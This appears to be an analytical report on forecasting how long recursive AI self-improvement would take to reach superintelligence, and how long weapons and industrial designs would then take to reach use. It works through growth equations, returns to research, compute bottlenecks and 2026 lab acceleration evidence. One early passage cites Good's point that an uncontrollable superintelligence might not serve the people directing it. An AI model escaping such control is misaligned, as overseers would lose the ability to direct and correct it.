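# Estimating the time from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence, and from superintelligence to weapons and defences in use

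## What the lead time is and which intervals follow it

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, so each gain speeds the next. If this continues far enough, it could produce superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A defence ministry or manufacturing firm planning for that prospect needs to estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence once AI begins to improve itself, and how much longer it would take for a superintelligence's designs to change what factories make and what armed forces can do.

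A single number for the whole span hides the fact that the work changes character along the way. Four intervals make it up:

1. From RSI to superintelligence. This is the lead time, and it needs a stated starting point.
2. From superintelligence to a finished design, one that an engineer could build from and has reason to trust.
3. From the design to production, when factories turn out working units in quantity.
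4. From production to use, when firms adopt the product or armed forces field it, which means delivering it to units with the training and supplies to use it.

The lead time consists mostly of thinking, which people and AI do on computers. Production is mostly physical, because someone has to find materials, build tools and run a production line. Use is also physical, and it depends on people learning new equipment and approving its purchase.

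Design falls in between, and where depends on the field. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because those fields advance through reasoning and simulation. They expect a smaller speed-up in drug development and high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A superintelligence might therefore finish attack software much faster than a new explosive, even if the explosive is the easier problem in theory.

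The later intervals can also differ greatly between two designs finished on the same day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of a virus and a vaccine, both of which AI could help design faster. The virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to recipients one at a time. Institutions add delays that faster design doesn't shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice.

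### From Good's argument to recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition matters to planners because a superintelligence that nobody can direct may still produce designs, but not the ones their government or firm asked for.

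Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. His premises allow for a machine that is twice as good at design but needs ten times as long to find the next improvement. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one, and he guessed, wrongly, that this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very high-quality artificial intelligence for a very long time. That objection applies to the design interval as much as to the lead time.

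In Good's account, the machine that sets off the explosion already surpasses every human, so superintelligence comes before the runaway improvement. Recent work starts the loop much earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the term RSI to everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains only multiply the speed of progress or soon die out. An intelligence explosion is narrower than RSI. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. RSI can therefore be well under way without an explosion, and it could in principle stall before reaching superintelligence, in which case the lead time would never end.

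### Software loops and hardware loops

AI can contribute to its own development through software or hardware. Software advances (better algorithms, training data and code) get more capability out of existing chips. Hardware advances bring better chips, or more of them.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, roughly estimates the trends involved. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute (the computing hardware available for training, running and experimenting on AI), investment in that hardware grows to about 2.5 times its previous level, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". AI that improves software affects the algorithmic factor of 3, and AI that improves chips affects the price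 factor of 1.5. The investment factor of 2.5 depends on investors and on how fast crews can build.

Software loops are faster because they have a shorter generation time, which is the time for one cycle of an AI helping to build its successor. Chan and colleagues point out that an improved AI system can resume research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design typically has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. They estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

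A toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 illustrates the difference. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes it as a case where AI supplies the labour that keeps computers getting faster, and computing speed first doubles in two years. The AIs doing this work then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the model predicts infinite speed after four years.

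The result changes if only part of the work can speed up. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if half of the original two years is research, which speeds up as Solomonoff supposed, and the other half is building and equipping a chip plant, which always takes a year, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years, 1.125 years, and never less than one. By the end of year four, computers are four times as fast, and the plant takes up most of the time needed for each further doubling.

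Software also has fixed delays, though they are shorter. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and a new idea about training has no effect until someone trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, added this delay to its model in 2026 and found that very fast outcomes became less likely. Developers can avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Experiments also need chips, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of compute would stop a loop that runs on software alone. Progress also slows as good ideas get harder to find, and whether a growing AI workforce outpaces that effect can be modelled with a growth equation.

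Hardware still belongs in the estimate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) leaves out the automation of chip research and production, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, adjusted its output. He raised the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%. He raised the chance of doing so within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because AI might by then be speeding up chip-making and the wider economy. The percentages are judgements, but it is sound to expect hardware to matter more the less software achieves in the first year.

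### Where superintelligence begins

The end point of the lead time is no easier to define than the start. The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, measured in standard deviations of human ability, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose the best human at some task is 4 standard deviations above the median, which is roughly one person in 30,000. The ASI would then have to be 8 further up, at 12. No human is near that level, so the threshold depends on extrapolating a bell curve far beyond the human range. In practical terms, the project pictures an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at that standard, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

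Genewein and colleagues instead compare ASI with organisations. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI outperforms large groups of experts across virtually all domains. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

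For weapons and industry, the comparison with organisations is more useful, because a major weapons programme is more or less a large group of experts working on one problem. The comparison also implies a duration. If an ASI must, by definition, beat a ten-year effort in a tenth of the time, then the cognitive work on a design problem of that size takes it a year at most. This limit does not cover test firings and materials trials. The AI Futures Project's definition sets a standard of quality but does not specify how fast any particular project would go, so a planner who adopts it has to estimate the design interval separately.

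The choice also affects which routes count. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which can run in parallel and boost one another:

- more compute, data and larger models
- a new kind of algorithm
- large collectives of AI agents that achieve together what none could alone
- recursive improvement, which can work through better code and designs, through data that one generation produces and the next learns from, or through a division of labour that frees resources for further growth.

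Millions of human-level systems running at high speed might well pass a test against expert groups but could fail one that demands work far better than the best individual's. A model of the recursive loop alone may give the wrong date even if it describes the loop correctly, because scaling or a new algorithm could account for much of the progress. Genewein and colleagues see no historical precedent for fitting such a model, and they leave open whether the loop would explode or taper off.

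### One timeline, nine lead times

All the dates in this example sequence are invented. In month 0, AI writes most of the code at a leading developer. In month 24, the developer has an automated coder, an AI that can replace its whole coding staff. In month 36, an AI matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI research no longer needs people. By month 42, AI equals the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It passes the AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence in month 48 and outperforms large expert groups in month 60.

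| Clock starts when… | …AI equals top experts | …AI far exceeds the best individuals | …AI outperforms large expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | 42 months | 48 months | 60 months |
| AI replaces the coding staff | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| AI replaces all AI researchers | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The answers in this example run from six months to five years, although everyone agrees about the events. Published forecasts also differ in where they start and stop counting. Lifland's percentages are for periods that start with the automated coder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, starts the "takeoff" at the superhuman AI researcher in its note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which would remove a year in the invented timeline. The interval "from AGI to ASI" has no fixed length either,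 since Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human, while the AI Futures Project's charts use the word for AI that equals top experts. The start of recursive self-improvement is just as loosely defined. By the figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026 but completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level supervision that August.

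A forecast's assumptions about policy can also shift the interval. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now conditional on development moving as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A planner who needs calendar dates has to account for the chance and length of any such delay, or the estimate will be too short.

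## Deciding whether recursive self-improvement has begun

RSI comes in degrees, so no single day marks its start. A forecaster has to choose an event and start the clock there. Four events are plausible candidates, and they run roughly from the easiest to reach to the hardest:

1. AI writes most of the code at a leading developer.
2. AI completes research projects on its own.
3. AI progress measurably speeds up, and AI is the main cause.
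4. Progress would keep accelerating even if the developer added no staff and no compute.

By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers but completing only a minority of research work on its own. There was a good but contested case that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a weaker case that it had done so at Google. The public evidence did not show that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips.

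### Code share and agent hours

AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues collect. The share must have passed half at some point in those 16 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurement that, by mid-August 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday.

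Neither figure measures acceleration. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week, and AI then adds 4,000 lines of test scripts and dashboards that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the research may be going no faster. Even when AI writes code the research needs, the other work still takes time. If coding takes up four weeks of a ten-week project, making it instant leaves six weeks, so the project goes only about 1.7 times faster even though AI writes 100% of the code. That share can't rise any further, so it wouldn't reflect any later acceleration.

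Agent hours measure effort, so an agent that spends a night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the same time finding a better training method. A company can also raise the total by buying more chips. Li and colleagues call such figures operational indicators and do not treat them as estimates of research labour. They add that OpenAI itself mentions growth in compute as a confounder and says that human steering still matters.

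A high share of AI-written code does not by itself show that AI progress has accelerated. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

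Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to conflict with the October report, but both could be true if the gains came after the October figures, or if he was using the term for any AI help in building the next model. The October report is based on measurements, so it should probably count for more until the lab publishes new ones.

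### Research without close supervision

Anthropic's second automation figure is closer to what a forecaster wants. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

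The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work is similar to the first quarter. Companies presumably hand the easiest work to AI first, in which case progress would slow as AI's share rises. When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn, it found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

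Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends largely on whether AI can choose good experiments as well as run them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always implemented them, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carries over to real projects, it weakens the argument that scarce chips will slow automated research, because choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips.

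It may not carry over to less well-defined work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could well be better than experts at picking the next experiment on a given problem but poor at deciding which problem is worth working on.

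Some definitions reserve the term RSI for the end of this process. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote that it had not yet reached that point.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when an AI succeeds at it half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. The AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds where the success rate is 50%. An AI with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It may finish them much faster, and it may fail at a 27-hour job of another kind.

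The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The relevant sign of acceleration is a shrinking doubling time. A model line that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 at equal intervals is improving at a constant exponential rate, so it is not accelerating in this sense. Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time fell from roughly seven months in the early data to about three since 2024, but that change began before AI could do much research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. The best fit was a separate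 trend for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Those models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training method can produce that pattern even if AI did not invent it.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. METR's usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the fast doublings in the record may only reflect models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

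The trend is still more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the timings contain a systematic error about as large as the differences between people. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but this has not been tested.

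Ordinary research is messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work, using a stricter success rate of 80%. For matched models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Planners can use time horizons to judge how soon AI might take over a kind of research task, but not to determine when AI began to speed up research.

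### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

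Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure falls to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

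METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought non-AI factors had probably helped in late 2025. This affects when to start counting the time to superintelligence, because progress may have sped up in October 2025 and AI may have become the main reason only some months later.

Readers cannot check the causal claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust too.

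Anthropic's doubling of pace in late 2025 could plausibly have come from large-scale reasoning training, which OpenAI benefited from earlier, rather than from AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in November 2026, observed that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, the frontier should be moving at about four times its original speed, but each company shows only one doubling.

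The data also allow other readings. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, a new class of Anthropic model, fits quite well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would even allow a jump with no change of pace, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on a handful of models, and such a short series is a weak basis for telling a lasting acceleration from a burst.

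AI was more likely than not speeding up Anthropic's progress by the autumn of 2026. METR's staff saw the internal evidence and took no payment, and their conclusion does not rest on the public index alone. The size of the effect and when it began are much less certain.

### How much faster research has to go

A doubling of overall progress implies a far larger change in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, meaning how much capability a fixed stock of compute yields. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is triple its previous rate.

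Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for AI causing only part of the speed-up and gets a range of four to nine times. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one.

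Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve, but this is weak confirmation. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The square-root rule is also an assumption. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling of progress would take an even larger boost.

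### Acceleration that sustains itself

A faster pace may result from one improvement in tools, after which progress settles at a new steady rate. For example, a hypothetical company that gains 10 points on an index one year and 20 in each of the next three has sped up once, while one that gains 10, 20, 40 and then 80 is still accelerating. METR's main estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it is consistent with either pattern.

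*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the stronger condition as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to make progress accelerate, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Drawing on the same work, they judged that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

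Leading developers are unlikely to freeze hiring and chip purchases to find out whether recursive self-improvement has begun, so an analyst has to subtract the effect of those inputs. The most useful indicator is the growth rate of software efficiency, recorded over several successive periods alongside the growth rates of experimental compute and research staff. If the growth rate of software efficiency keeps rising while the other two stay constant, AI is probably causing the acceleration. If all three rise together, the cause is unclear. A single fast year is not enough evidence, because a one-off advance such as reasoning training could explain it. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would help, but it redacted them.

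### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic says it has met the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. According to Cotra, this means the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI was contributing much, and automation, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic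 risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic's S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The amended version of 10 November said that Anthropic had based that statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, however, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

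10 November is therefore a poor start date. It is when a company changed its forecast, and the pace of research may not have changed that week. The statement is more useful as evidence that a well-informed developer expects AI to at least double its rate of progress, which helps in estimating the lead time.

### Choosing and stating a start date

The following steps should produce a date that someone else can check and use.

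1. Choose the event that the forecasting method requires. A calculation that assumes AI does all the research has to start when AI can do all the research. Starting it at 80% of code would put superintelligence too early.
2. Name the developer. On the evidence up to October 2026, a clock based on measured acceleration could be running at Anthropic and not at Google DeepMind.
3. Give a range of dates, and say whether anyone has observed the event or only expects it.
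4. Record how fast compute and research staff were growing, and how much of the speed-up the source attributes to AI.
5. Work out the lead time again from one earlier event and one later one, keeping the date of superintelligence fixed, to show how much of the answer depends on the definition.
6. Say what would move the date, such as the release of redacted data or another year of measurements.

A forecaster could state the start date like this: "The forecast period starts when AI becomes the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic, between October 2025 and October 2026. METR's estimate supports this, but most of the evidence on cause is private. Training compute was still growing, and the acceleration may not be self-sustaining." If the forecast instead starts at full automation of research, that date is still in the future, and the forecaster has to add the wait until then. The growth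 equation for that later phase also needs an estimate of whether research labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

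## Calculating the lead time from the returns to research

Once AI does all the research, the workforce of AI researchers keeps growing, but new ideas get steadily harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for how these two effects combine. With central estimates for its inputs, the pace of software progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. With other inputs that fit the evidence, the same increase could take anywhere from about six months to several decades. The equation also doesn't specify how much progress superintelligence requires.

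### The growth equation

The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, or how much a fixed amount of compute can achieve, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. If A is 1 in 2024 and the algorithms of 2025 need a third of the training compute for the same result, A is 3 in 2025. E is effective research labour, from people or AI.

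The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and if it is below 1, the pace less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents equal 1, the workforce has to double every time software quality doubles to keep quality growing at the same percentage rate.

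While people do the research, E grows only as fast as developers can hire. After full automation, software supplies the labour. Software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A then gives the growth rate:

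growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement enlarges the workforce by less than the next improvement requires, and progress slows. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Put another way, r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The threshold is also 1, but the two numbers agree only when β is close to 1.)

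The step E = kA is exact only if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a trained model needs to run. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency instead. Better training produces more capable AIs rather than more of them, so the step then assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

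The AI workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

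### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The next four take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the ninth takes half a month. Nine doublings add up to:

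4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

They chose nine doublings because the growth rate passes ten times its starting value after about 8.5, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings multiply software quality by 512, but the equation doesn't connect 512, or any other number, to superintelligence. A forecaster has to decide how many doublings are enough, and how much that decision matters depends on r.

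The table below applies the equation to different values of r, with β fixed at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a 90% interval for computer vision, one of the three subfields that Chan and colleagues averaged. The lowest and highest values of r in the table are the ends of that interval.

| Returns to research (r) | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 9 doublings (512-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
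|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 34 months | 98 months | 955 months |
| 1.00 | 23 months | 41 months | 90 months |
| 1.39 | 14 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 2.09 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |

The number of doublings hardly matters when r is well above 1, because the later ones take almost no time. It matters a lot when r is below 1. If r is 0.73, superintelligence would take about 80 years if it needs a million-fold improvement, but less than three years if it needs a 32-fold improvement.

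The same calculation for nine doublings gives 6 to 34 months with the interval for language models, and 6 months to 34 years with the interval for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. The language-model interval probably deserves the most weight, because today's leading systems are based on language models.

Every figure in the table is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. Ho and Whitfill use a slower rate of software progress, about threefold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. At that rate, the 17 months become 29. However, both rates describe research by a few thousand people with some AI help. If millions of AI researchers doubled the initial pace, all the times would halve.

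The exponents are less reliable than their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that errors in the two exponents largely cancel out in r. But the time each doubling takes depends on the difference between λ and β, so a good estimate of r isn't enough to calculate it. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, r is still 1.39, but nine doublings take 21 months.

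### How researchers estimate r

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of research inputs with the growth of software quality. Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers in each subfield as a stand-in for research labour. For software quality, they had only one average growth rate per subfield, so they assumed steady progress. They then started with a broad range of possible values for r and used Bayesian inference to narrow it with the data. The central estimates were about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision.

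Their second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. In natural-log units, which make growth rates easier to combine, those rates are 1.3 and 0.85. Compute made up about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. Total inputs grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, while software quality grew by about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

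Both methods leave out some of the relevant research. A count of language papers excludes work in computer vision, which inspired a technique used in the transformer, the design behind most language models. OpenAI's headcount excludes the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

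Rising compute could have the opposite effect, because researchers had more compute every year and some of their improvements help much only at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer brings large gains when there is plenty of training compute and fairly small ones when there is little. Historical estimates may therefore attribute to research some gains that depended on growing compute. A software-only loop would have roughly fixed compute, and r would then be lower than the historical record suggests.

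The true value of r may also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better software for using tools. And if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, better AI adds more to research than one would estimate from a headcount.

Computer chess has much better records of progress, because engines have ratings that go back years. The comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower estimate for chess, 0.83, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. Overall, the evidence puts r near 1, with more of the central estimates above 1 than below. None of the figures in the table above allow for shortages of anything except ideas.

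### Compute for experiments

The equation has no term for experimental compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the idea that cognitive labour alone drives progress as a critical assumption, because experiments probably also play a big role.

How much a shortage of chips would slow progress depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means when compute is fixed:

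- If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing and choosing experiments better. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 after multiplying it by labour's share of research inputs.
- If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

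They estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that response implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour and compute can easily replace each other.

The result reverses if progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

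Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

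Ho and Whitfill tried the middle case, with σ at 1 and labour's share at one third. This divides every estimate of r by three and puts all their central estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues' estimate falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and nine doublings then take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

The 23-year estimate is based on developers never buying another chip. If compute for experiments and for running AI researchers instead keeps growing 3.7-fold a year, like OpenAI's recent spending, nine doublings take about 26 months. Progress speeds up until software quality doubles every two and a half months, then stays at that pace. Compute would grow 50-fold in three years at this rate, so the growth can't last long, but the nine doublings may be finished before it ends. In this middle case, a forecast of chip purchases matters more than a better estimate of r.

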